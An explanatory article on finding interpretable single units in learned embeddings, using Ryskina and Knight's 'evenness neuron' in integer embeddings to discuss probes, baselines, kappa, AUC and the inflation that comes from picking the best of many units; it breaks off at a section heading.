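# Single interpretable units in learned vectors: the "evenness" dimension and the risks of choosing a unit by training accuracy

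## Vectors, units and how a single unit is scored

In machine learning, an embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, an integer or a passage of text. Sometimes one entry in the list appears to track a property that people recognise. For example, it may be high for even integers and low for odd ones, or high for French text and low for everything else. Researchers usually find such an entry by scoring every entry against labelled examples and keeping the one with the best score. Ryskina and Knight (2021) did this in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, which reported an "evenness neuron" in embeddings of integers. The search is easy, but it is much harder to work out what the best score implies about the rest of the vector or the model that produced it.

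### Where the numbers come from

Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which items appear. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (the distributional hypothesis). The simplest embedding is a count of contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build one from four snippets of text by counting how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear within four words of a target word. "Cherry" gets the vector [1, 0, 1] and "information" gets [1, 1, 0]. In all of Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" appears near it twice, while "pie" appears near "digital" 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times.

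Each entry in a count vector has a label; the third, for example, counts only "pie". But the vector needs an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Practical methods compress the same statistics into a few hundred numbers or fewer. These numbers have no labels, because nobody decides what each one stands for. Ryskina and Knight applied such methods to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers, treating integers as words. Even integers presumably appear together more often than they would by chance, so a model can learn something about evenness without anyone labeling integers as even.

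### Units and directions

The vectors in this table are invented, and have three numbers each where a real embedding might have a hundred.

| Integer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | odd |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | even |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | odd |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | even |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | odd |
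| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | even |

A unit is the entry at one fixed position in the vector, considered across all the items. "Component" and "dimension" mean the same thing. "Neuron" properly means a unit in one of a network's hidden layers, though Ryskina and Knight also use the word for an entry of an embedding.

A direction is a weighted combination of units. Reading a vector along a direction means multiplying each unit by its weight and adding up the results, as the fifth column does with weights 1, 1 and 0. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and very few directions are of this kind. The well-known examples in word embeddings combine more than one unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions the gender direction, which is the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

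### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a vector. The usual choice is logistic regression. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, the classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then turns z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and assigns the item to the class when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero.

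A single-unit probe has only one input, so z = wx + b, and (for a positive weight) z is above zero exactly when x is above −b/w. The probe therefore classifies integers by a single threshold on x. For unit 2, a weight of 10 and a bias of −1 put the threshold at 0.1. For the integer 2, the probe computes z = 3, a probability of 0.95 that the integer is even. For the integer 5, it computes z = 2 and wrongly assigns a probability of 0.88 to even. The other four integers fall on the correct side, for a score of five out of six. No threshold on unit 1 or unit 3 gets more than four right.

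A whole-vector probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum of all the units. With hand-picked weights of 10, 10 and 0 and no bias, it labels an integer "even" if unit 1 plus unit 2 is above zero, and it classifies all six integers correctly. Unit 1 is a poor guide to parity on its own, but its large negative value for 5 cancels the misleading value in unit 2.

### Choosing a unit and reporting its score

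With three units and six integers anyone can see which column looks promising. With hundreds of units researchers need a procedure, and the procedure needs two sets of labelled examples. The selection set is the one on which they decide which unit is best; often it doubles as the probe's training set. The held-out set plays no part in choosing the unit or in fitting the probe. The basic recipe is then:

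1. Fit a single-unit probe to each unit on the selection set.
2. Keep the unit with the best score there.
3. Leave the unit, its weight and its bias alone, and score them on the held-out set.

Suppose the selection set is the integers 1 to 4 and the held-out set is 5 and 6. On the selection set, the best thresholds on units 1 and 3 each classify three of the four integers correctly, and the best threshold on unit 2 classifies all four. Any threshold on unit 2 between −0.2 and 0.4 achieves this, and the midpoint is 0.1. On the held-out set, the midpoint threshold classifies 6 correctly but 5 incorrectly, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Two examples are far too few to estimate accuracy, but drops like this are common when a unit is chosen by its score, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

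Studies differ in how they rank the units at the second step. Ryskina and Knight chose by accuracy on the integers 1 to 1000 and reported the result on 1001 to 2000. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, includes a baseline that fits one logistic regression per neuron and keeps the neuron with the largest log-likelihood, which is higher when correct answers are confident and lower when mistakes are confident. Some rankings need no probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists several options, including the absolute difference between a unit's mean values in the two classes. On the integers 1 to 4, that difference is 0.85 for unit 2, against 0.15 and 0.10 for units 1 and 3. The rankings agree here but may not agree on real data, where "the best unit" means the best by a particular measure.

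### What counts as a good score

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is close to meaningless without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical experiment that returns 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with.

According to OEIS's *Number of primes between n·1000 and (n+1)·1000*, there are 168 primes below 1000 and 135 between 1000 and 2000. So 865 of the 1,000 integers in Ryskina and Knight's held-out set are not prime, and a rule that always answers "not prime" is right 86.5% of the time. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Logistic regression learns the same rule when a unit carries no information about primality. The weight ends up near zero and the bias settles near −1.6 to match the 16.8% of primes in the selection set,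 so every integer gets a probability of about 0.168, well below 0.5. A unit with no connection to primes can therefore score about 87%. Ryskina and Knight report this baseline as 0.87, and none of the single units they chose for primality scored above it.

For evenness the classes are equal in size and the baseline is 50%. Other properties have more classes. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, probe number embeddings for the remainder after division by T, and guessing is right half the time when T is 2 but a tenth of the time when T is 10. To put such tasks on one scale they report Cohen's kappa, which for T balanced classes is

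κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so that 0 is chance and 1 (or 100%) is perfect. An accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.20 for T = 2 and 0.56 for T = 10. The five out of six that unit 2 scored in the toy table becomes 0.67. "Balanced" matters in this definition. Someone who applied the formula to primality with T = 2 would credit the "not prime" rule with a kappa of 0.73. For unequal classes the general version of kappa replaces 1/T with the agreement that chance would produce given how often each label occurs, and the rule drops back to 0.

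AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold, unlike accuracy and kappa. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses it in this sense to evaluate probes. The toy table has nine pairs of one even and one odd integer. Unit 2 is higher for the even member in eight of them (the exception is 6 against 5), so its AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A score that is the same for every item has an AUC of 0.5, because ties count half, no matter how unbalanced the classes are.

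Gurnee and colleagues prefer the F1 score for rare properties. It combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) with recall (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). The "not prime" rule never flags a prime, so its recall is zero.

### Contained, carried, used

A reader might draw three conclusions from a good score: that the vector contains the property, that one unit carries it, and that the model uses that unit. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

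A whole-vector probe that beats the baseline on held-out data supports the claim that the vector contains the property, but a probe's failure is weaker evidence that the property is absent. Unit 3 in the toy table, for example, is the integer divided by ten, so it determines the parity, but no threshold on it does better than four out of six. A linear probe tests whether the property is "linearly accessible", in the words of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. A probe with hidden layers can recover more, but it can also memorise more. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far its accuracy falls. If it barely falls, the original score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise rather than anything in the vectors.

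Supporting the claim that one unit carries the property requires a good held-out score from that unit alone, and preferably a comparison with the whole vector. Even then, the unit may stand out only because of the choice of coordinates. If we replace unit 1 in the toy table with the sum of units 1 and 2, the new table has a perfect evenness unit, which the old one lacked. No information is lost, because subtracting unit 2 recovers the old unit 1, and the next layer of a network could build that subtraction into its weights and produce the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues argue on these grounds that it makes no sense to analyse the individual units of a word embedding. They say this changes where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because that distinguishes the units from other directions and makes properties more likely to line up with them. They call this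 a privileged basis.

Recent measurements weaken the argument somewhat. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one language model to its most correlated unit in another, choosing the match on one set of sentences and measuring the correlation on a different set. They repeated this after a random rotation, which mixes the units but preserves all distances between vectors. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after rotation. The gap is small, but it was in the same direction in all 12 pairs of models, and the match with linguistic features such as grammatical well-formedness also weakened under rotation. So units in these models are not quite arbitrary. However, the analysis leaves out the embedding layer, where Elhage and colleagues' objection applies most strongly.

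Neither kind of score touches the claim that the model uses the unit. The researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream ever reads. Belinkov cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's vectors and found that a property could be easy to probe for and yet make little difference to word prediction when it was gone. (For some embeddings the question doesn't arise. One of Ryskina and Knight's methods factorises a table of counts, and there is no network behind the vectors to do any using.)

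To test whether a model uses a unit, researchers change the unit's value inside the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output with the original. A crude enough change to a vector will disturb the output whatever information the unit carries, so Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also require that the intervention change only the property being tested. An intervention on tense, for example, should turn "sleeps" into "slept" and not into a different verb.

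## An "evenness" unit in embeddings of integers

Ryskina and Knight presented their study in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. Mathematicians often form hypotheses by noticing patterns in numbers, and the researchers wanted to see whether embeddings could help automate that step. Besides observing the evenness neuron, they ran experiments to test whether the embeddings could complete a sequence or solve an analogy such as "5 is to 36 as 6 is to what?" (the answer is 49).

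### Sequences as sentences

The study used a version of OEIS with about 336,000 sequences, each listing only its first terms, 43 on average. Ryskina and Knight treated each sequence as a sentence and each integer as a word, so the 8 in the Fibonacci numbers and the 8 in the powers of two count as two occurrences of the same word. They trained on 90% of the sequences and replaced any integer that occurred fewer than three times in that training set with a shared "unknown" symbol.

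Knowing which integers are even helps a model trained this way, because many sequences contain only even terms or only odd ones, so the visible terms are a strong clue to the parity of a missing one. In *IntSeqBERT*, Nakasho (2026) hid some of the terms in OEIS sequences and trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to fill them in. One of the models treated integers as words, as Ryskina and Knight did, and predicted the parity of the hidden terms with 81.4% accuracy. This figure reflects how much the context reveals about a term's parity, but it doesn't measure what the term's own embedding contains.

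Ryskina and Knight trained three kinds of embedding on the sequences. One came from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Its first layer is a table with a row of weights for each integer, and these rows are the embeddings. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network, so they come to hold information that helps the LSTM make its predictions.

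Latent semantic analysis (LSA) uses singular value decomposition instead of a neural network. It starts with a table that has a row for each integer and a column for each sequence, and compresses the columns into a smaller number of units. The first unit is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for as much of the table as possible. Each later unit is the combination that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, up to the number of units the researcher chose.

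An invented corpus of three short sequences shows how the decomposition can produce a parity unit. The sequences are the even numbers (2, 4, 6, 8), the odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7) and the primes (2, 3, 5, 7). The table marks which integers each sequence contains and gives the first two units of the decomposition.

| Integer | Evens | Odds | Primes | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
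| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

Unit 2 is three times the "evens" column minus the "odds" column, divided by √10. It is positive for every even integer and negative for every odd one. No one specified an evenness unit in advance. The decomposition produces one because the difference between even and odd integers is one of the largest patterns in the table. A unit is unlikely to be this clean in the real corpus, which has hundreds of thousands of columns.

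FastText, the third method, uses skip-gram, which learns a vector for each item by using the item to predict its neighbours. It can also learn vectors for fragments of an item's written form and build the item's vector from them. For integers, the fragments are runs of digits. Because the last digit determines whether an integer is even, FastText could learn parity from the fragments, regardless of which sequences the integer appears in. Ryskina and Knight trained FastText both with and without the fragments, which provides a useful comparison.

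They compared these embeddings with three that other researchers had trained on English text, where "1500" is treated as an ordinary word. GloVe was trained on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), SkipGram on Wikipedia, and a second FastText on Wikipedia, web pages and news. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, found that GloVe and word2vec (a family of methods that includes skip-gram) accurately encode the magnitude of numbers up to 1,000. Magnitude is almost no help with parity, because parity changes with every integer, so any threshold on a unit that tracks size leaves about as many even integers as odd ones on each side.

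### The printed values of unit 156

The evenness neuron is element 156 of the LSTM embeddings. Ryskina and Knight describe it as positive for even integers and negative for odd ones, and print its values for the integers from 1 to 10:

| Odd integer | Unit 156 | Even integer | Unit 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | −0.31 | 8 | 0.39 |
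| 9 | −0.02 | 10 | 0.43 |

Nine of the ten signs fit the description. The exception is 1, which is odd but has a value of 0.15.

The unit separates these ten integers perfectly (AUC = 1), though not at zero. The lowest even value is 0.26 and the highest odd value is 0.15, so a single-unit probe can classify all ten correctly with a threshold of 0.2. The odd values are also less negative than the description implies. Three of the five are within 0.1 of zero, and only 7 is far below it. The even integers average 0.35 and the odd ones −0.06, so "high for even integers and close to zero for odd ones" would be a more accurate summary.

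Ryskina and Knight add that the pattern holds up to 50 with a few exceptions. If "a few" means three to five, the sign of the unit gives the right parity for 90% to 94% of these integers, well above the 50% baseline. This evidence is limited because small integers are by far the most common in OEIS, so the LSTM was trained on them the most. Also, the more units a model has, the more likely it is that one of them fits a short list of integers by chance.

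The number of units in the LSTM embeddings is unclear. Ryskina and Knight describe the vectors as 100-dimensional in their text, but their appendix gives the LSTM a hidden size of 200. The figure in the text cannot be right for these embeddings, because a vector with an element 156 must have more than 100 elements. The appendix is not conclusive, because hidden size usually refers to the network's internal state. Embedding length and the number of hidden units are separate settings in *word language model*, an example script for the PyTorch machine-learning library that trains networks of this kind. The natural guess is an embedding length of 200, which would mean that a search for an evenness unit had twice as many candidates as the text implies.

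### Scoring units on larger integers

Ryskina and Knight also ran a more systematic test, in which they trained logistic regression classifiers on the integers from 1 to 1000 and tested them on the integers from 1001 to 2000. The classifiers predicted divisibility by 2, 3 and 4, and primality. For each embedding, the researchers trained one classifier on the whole vector and one on each unit, then kept the unit whose classifier was most accurate on the training integers.

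The embedding models were trained on integers from both ranges, because this split is separate from the division of the sequences into training and test sets. Training updated the LSTM's row for 1500 on every training sequence that contains 1500, but the probe was not trained on any of the integers in its test range.

These are the accuracies that Ryskina and Knight report for evenness:

| Embedding | Trained on | Chosen single unit | Whole vector |
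|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | OEIS | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| LSA | OEIS | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| FastText with digit fragments | OEIS | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| FastText without digit fragments | OEIS | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| GloVe | web text | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The baseline is 0.50, and flipping a coin for each of the 1,000 integers would give a score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. The single unit from GloVe scores within that range, and every other score in the table is well outside it.

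The choice of unit did not inflate any of these scores, because the unit was chosen on 1 to 1000 and scored on 1001 to 2000. If none of the LSTM's units had information about parity, the chosen one would have scored about 0.50. It scored 0.69, a kappa of 0.38. A probe would get the same score if it classified 38% of the integers correctly and the rest at random.

The score could still underestimate what one unit can do, because the unit with the best accuracy on small integers need not be the best on large ones. Another unit of the same LSTM might have scored above 0.69. The study also does not report whether the unit chosen for the LSTM was 156. If it was, the unit that looked so clear on the first ten integers gets nearly a third of the larger ones wrong. If not, 156 did no better than the chosen unit on 1 to 1000 and could score higher or lower than 0.69 on the larger integers.

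The scores on 1 to 1000 are also missing, and the 0.69 is hard to interpret without them. If the unit scored 0.95 on this selection set and 0.69 on the held-out set, it would be a good evenness unit for small integers, with a rule that fails for larger ones. If it scored 0.71 on the selection set, it would be a mediocre evenness unit throughout, with a stable rule. The values of unit 156 for integers up to 50 suggest the first case, but only if 156 is the unit in question, and 50 integers are weak evidence about the other 950.

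### One unit against the whole vector

In most rows of the table, the single unit's score greatly understates how much information about parity the vector contains. The clearest case is FastText without digit fragments. The whole-vector probe scored 1.00 to two decimal places, while the best single unit the search found scored 0.59, for a kappa of 0.18. Parity was linearly accessible in this embedding, but a researcher who looked only at single units would conclude that it was barely encoded. The gap was smaller for the LSTM, where the chosen unit was wrong on about 310 of the 1,000 integers and the whole vector on about 70.

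The two versions of FastText also show how weakly the two scores are connected. Adding the digit fragments raised the single-unit score from 0.59 to 0.78 but did not change the whole-vector score. Ranking the two embeddings by their best unit would suggest a large difference in how well they encode parity, even though a linear probe recovers parity perfectly from both. The version without fragments is better evidence about OEIS because it had no access to the digits, so it must have learned parity from the sequences in which each integer appears.

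With LSA the order reverses, and the single unit (0.80) beats the whole vector (0.62). The whole-vector probe could have put all its weight on that unit, so it presumably fit the integers from 1 to 1000 at least as well. But training fitted its weights to those integers, and some of the units that helped there may have been useless or misleading above 1000. A single-unit probe has only a weight and a bias to adjust, so it has fewer ways to overfit.

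The way LSA works suggests a more specific reason. An integer that appears in few sequences has a row with few non-zero entries, so its compressed vector tends to be short. If larger integers have shorter vectors, the weighted sum in the whole-vector probe shrinks towards zero while the bias stays the same, so the bias increasingly determines the prediction. A single-unit probe would be affected much less if the unit's sign followed parity and the threshold were near zero. Ryskina and Knight's scores are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

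The best single unit in the table comes from LSA, possibly because singular value decomposition puts the largest patterns in the data on separate units, as it did in the toy corpus. Skip-gram has no preferred axes, because it uses its vectors only through products that stay the same when all the axes are rotated together.

Ryskina and Knight write that LSA and the text-trained embeddings perform at the level of the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the evenness scores. Against a baseline of 0.50, the LSA unit scored 0.80, the best single-unit score in the study. The whole GloVe vector scored 0.76, which shows that an embedding can learn something about parity from ordinary web text. Even the whole LSA vector's score of 0.62 is far outside the range that guessing would produce. Their description does fit GloVe's single unit.

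The source of the text-trained embedding also matters. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on English text, and a linear probe for parity on its number embeddings stayed at chance. The LSTM that Ryskina and Knight trained on integer sequences reached 0.93 with the whole vector. The networks differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that an LSTM can learn parity in a linearly readable form when the training data make parity useful enough.

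### Why the change of range matters

A more usual way to test a probe is to hold out a random part of the integers. Fu and colleagues randomly divide the numbers from 0 to 999 into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. The held-out numbers therefore come from the same range as the training numbers. Ryskina and Knight's held-out integers are all larger than any integer in the selection set, so their scores measure whether a rule fitted to small integers extends to larger ones. This test is harder, which also makes a low score harder to interpret.

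Larger integers are much rarer in OEIS. In *Sloane's Gap*, Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) counted how often each integer up to 10,000 occurs in the encyclopedia and found that the count falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.33. By that rule, an integer near 1500 occurs about a quarter as often as one near 500. The difference is far greater for the smallest integers, with 15 occurring 34,183 times and 1730 occurring 106 times. The database has roughly doubled since then, but the shape of the curve matters more here than the totals. In Nakasho's more recent figures, 52.7% of all terms are below 100 in size.

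The larger integers also appear in different kinds of sequence. According to Gauvrit and colleagues, OEIS stores roughly the first 180 digits of each sequence. At that length, the list of even numbers stops at 154 and the list of primes at 347. So 1500 never appears in the LSTM's training data as part of the plain list of even numbers, where the connection with parity is most obvious. The integers from 1001 to 2000 appear in sequences that grow faster, such as 2n², which reaches 1058 at its 23rd term and 1922 at its 31st. All the terms of 2n² are even, so the LSTM can still learn parity from these sequences, but from fewer and more varied examples.

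Rarity could therefore plausibly explain the LSTM's weak single-unit score. The embedding table starts with random numbers, which training changes gradually. A rare integer may keep more of its random starting values, which would obscure any pattern the unit shows for common integers.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found this effect in two large language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 by frequency and compared the distances between embeddings at the start and the end of training. The final distances still correlated with the random initial ones in every group except that of the most common words. Less common words keep this trace of the random start because, in these models, a batch of text updates only the rows of the input table whose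 words occur in it.

The analogy has limits. Papadimitriou and Prince also found that the embeddings of rarer words change more with each occurrence, which partly makes up for there being fewer occurrences. Some networks also use the same table for their input and output layers. Every row of a shared table is updated at every training step, because training adjusts the scores of all the words the model might have predicted, so the rows for rare words are less likely to stay near their random starting values.

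Ryskina and Knight's table provides a stronger objection. FastText without digit fragments was trained on the same sequences, with the same few occurrences of the larger integers, and a probe on its whole vector predicted their parity perfectly. A probe on the LSTM's whole vector reached 0.93. So 1500 is not too rare for its embedding to encode that it is even. If rarity explains the 0.69, it must be because scarce data weaken one unit of the LSTM more than the vector as a whole. That is possible, since a whole-vector probe can combine many weak signals and average out their noise, but nobody has shown it.

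A unit can also fail in the new range without becoming any noisier. For example, a unit might track size as well as parity, with a value of 0.0004n + 0.2 for even n and 0.0004n − 0.2 for odd n. A threshold of 0.2 classifies every integer from 1 to 1000 correctly, because the lowest even value is 0.2008 and the highest odd value is 0.1996. At 1001 the value is 0.2004, and every odd integer after that is also above the threshold. The probe therefore labels all the integers from 1001 to 2000 as even, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

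Between 1001 and 2000, every even integer still has a higher value in this unit than every odd one, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.6 would again classify them all correctly. AUC can therefore distinguish this kind of drift from real noise, which accuracy at a fixed threshold cannot do. The example is invented, but a unit that mixes size and parity is plausible, since even embeddings trained on text encode size well.

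Simple additions to the test would distinguish the explanations. A random split within 1 to 1000 would show how well the chosen unit classifies new integers from the same range. The AUC on 1001 to 2000 would show whether the unit still ranks even integers above odd ones. The rarity explanation can also be tested on integers of similar size, because they can differ a great deal in how often they occur. Gauvrit and colleagues found that 99.7% of primes between 301 and 10,000 belong to a distinctly more frequent group of integers, against about 7% of non-primes. If rarity causes the errors, an evenness unit should make fewer mistakes on primes than on other odd integers of similar size.

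### Units that only match the baseline

Accuracies for the other properties are harder to interpret because the classes are unequal. There are 333 multiples of 3 between 1001 and 2000, so a rule that always answers "not divisible by 3" is right 667 times out of 1,000. The single units chosen for divisibility by 3 only match this baseline of 0.67. Their accuracy is close to the LSTM's 0.69 for evenness, but the evenness unit has a kappa of 0.38, while a unit that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero.

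Accuracy is even more misleading for primality. No chosen unit beats the baseline of 0.87, but that baseline is higher than any single-unit score for evenness, so someone who compared accuracies across properties would wrongly conclude that these embeddings have better primality units than evenness units.

Comparing scores on the two ranges doesn't reveal the problem either. Primes become less common as integers grow, so always answering "not prime" is right 83.2% of the time on the selection set and 86.5% on the held-out set. Researchers are usually reassured that a probe has not overfitted when its held-out score is higher than its selection score, but here a unit that contains no information would score 3.3 points higher on the held-out set.

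A score at the baseline also doesn't prove that a unit is uninformative. Suppose an embedding had a perfect evenness unit. Every prime above 2 is odd, so this unit would rule out half of the integers from 1001 to 2000 as primes. But only 135 of the 500 odd integers in that range are prime (27%), as are 167 of the 500 in the selection range (about 33%). Because both shares are below one half, a logistic regression on this unit would still predict "not prime" every time and score exactly 86.5%. Its AUC, with odd integers ranked above even ones, would be about 0.79. Ryskina and Knight's single-unit scores for primality are compatible with units like this one and with units that have nothing to do with primes.

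Comparisons of whole vectors do pick up some of this structure. Ryskina and Knight averaged the embeddings of small sets of integers and listed the other integers nearest to each average. Starting from 5, 13 and 29, they got 19, 7, 17, 3, 9 and 23, and from 73, 97 and 83 they got 79, 71, 67, 89, 77 and 103. Ten of these twelve are prime, but all twelve are odd and close in size to the starting integers, and primes are common among small odd numbers, which weakens the evidence for primality. A third set, 729, 1024 and 243, gave a more convincing result. Its nearest integers were 2187, 81, 256, 64, 27 and 512, all powers of 2 or 3, which parity and size cannot explain.

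Divisibility by 3 may also be easier to detect in whole vectors than in any single unit. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (2022) describes Transformers trained on integer sequences and measures the angle between the embeddings of every pair of integers. The similarities form visible lines that correspond to common divisors, and the lines are clearest for multiples of 6 and 12. Parity alone would not favour 6 over other even numbers, so these vectors also contain information about divisibility by 3. The model and training data differ from Ryskina and Knight's, so the pattern does not establish how their embeddings are organised.

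### Other seeds, random labels and the LSTM's own use

Ryskina and Knight did not retrain the LSTM from a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Position 156 is arbitrary, so any evenness unit in a second run would probably be at a different position. The second run might also have no such unit and instead spread parity over many units, while the whole-vector probe did just as well.

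The seed can even determine whether a network learns a general rule. Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. With one optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the network learned to add unseen pairs under one seed but never did under the other. The task and type of network were different, but the result is a reason to treat a single run as a single observation. Nakasho's results on OEIS also come from one seed.

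Another missing control is to repeat the search for the best unit many times with random labels. This would measure how well the best of 100 or 200 units fits by chance. The control matters little for the 0.69 result, which comes from integers not used to choose the unit. It matters more for the description of unit 156, which is based on integers up to 50, all within the range used to select the unit. A fair version of the control would use only those integers and the same rule about signs.

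Finally, the study did not test whether the LSTM uses the unit. This question has an answer for the LSTM, unlike for LSA, because the LSTM is a working network. A researcher could change unit 156 in the embedding of 7 from −0.31 to 0.39, its value for 8. If the LSTM then continued sequences as if the number were even, that would be evidence that the unit matters to the network, and the test would not need a probe. If the predictions stayed the same, the LSTM might be getting parity information from the rest of the vector, which contains plenty of it, as the whole-vector score of 0.93 shows.

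## What choosing the best of many units does to the score

The best of 200 units will appear to follow parity to some degree even if none of them has any connection with it. To judge a find like unit 156, it helps to know how well the best unit would score by chance. This is easy to calculate for an imaginary embedding in which a fair coin flip decides whether each unit is positive or negative for each integer.

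### Ten integers and fifty integers

For the integers from 1 to 10, a coin-flip unit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong signs. One pattern has no errors and ten have a single error, so 11 patterns fit at least nine integers. A unit that is negative for even integers and positive for odd ones would be just as good a find, which adds another 11. The probability is therefore 22/1,024, or about 2.1%, and the expected number of such units among 200 is

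200 × 22/1,024 ≈ 4.3

Nine of the ten signs printed for unit 156 fit its description. A search through 200 random units has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that fits this well, so the printed values are what such a search would normally produce.

A threshold of 0.2 separates the ten values perfectly, but this is only slightly more impressive. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten integers have the highest values, and two of them put all the even integers on one side. Among 200 random units, we would expect 200 × 2/252 ≈ 1.6 to separate the integers this well.

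The pattern that Ryskina and Knight report up to 50 is much stronger evidence. If "a few exceptions" means at most five, the number of sign patterns that qualify is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

out of 2⁵⁰, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. Doubling for the two signs and multiplying by 200 units gives an expected number of 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than one in a million. A searcher who could also move the threshold away from zero would have more chances, but the expected number would still be below one in 100,000.

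This conclusion doesn't depend much on what "a few" means. If we allow up to ten exceptions, the expected number of random units that fit the pattern is 0.005, and it doesn't reach one until about 15 exceptions. The pattern up to 50 is therefore not due to chance, although the ten printed values alone are weak evidence.

### The expected best accuracy

The same reasoning gives the accuracy to expect from the best unit on a larger selection set. Suppose there are n examples, half of them even. A coin-flip unit classifies each one correctly with probability 0.5, so its accuracy is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of

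√(0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.5/√n

The standard error is the typical distance between the unit's measured accuracy and 0.5. For 100 examples it is 0.05, and for 1,000 it is about 0.016. When n is large, the accuracy is close to 0.5 plus the standard error times a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because the probe can use either sign, a unit that is wrong 60% of the time is as useful as one that is right 60% of the time, and only the size of the draw matters. So for N units,

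expected best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + (0.5/√n) × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected size of the largest of N draws, ignoring sign. It is about 2.97 for 200 units. For 131,000 units, a realistic number for a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of a very large set), it is about 4.60.

| Units searched | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
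| 131,000 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

No unit in this table contains any information about parity. Using 655 times as many units increases the inflation by about half, while using ten times as many examples cuts it by more than two thirds. The figures are slightly too low for a real probe because it also fits its threshold to the selection set.

The formula assumes that the units are independent, but real units are often correlated. If all 200 units were copies of one another, the search would have only one real candidate, and the expected best accuracy on 100 examples would fall from 0.65 to 0.54. Independent units are the worst case for normally distributed scores, so the table gives something close to an upper limit. Correlation doesn't change the average counts given earlier. An average of 4.3 units would still fit nine of the ten integers by chance, but they would tend to occur together, so many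 searches would find none and a few would find many.

Choosing the highest-scoring unit can also miss a unit that carries the property. Suppose one of the 200 units has a true accuracy of 0.60 and the rest have a true accuracy of 0.50. On 100 examples, the 0.60 unit will usually score between 0.50 and 0.70, while the best of the others will score about 0.65. The search will pick one of the others roughly four times out of five, and that unit will score about 0.50 on new examples. A researcher might then conclude that no unit carries the property, when the selection set was too small to find the one that does. With 1,000 examples, the search would nearly always pick the right unit.

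### Where fresh data helps and where it doesn't

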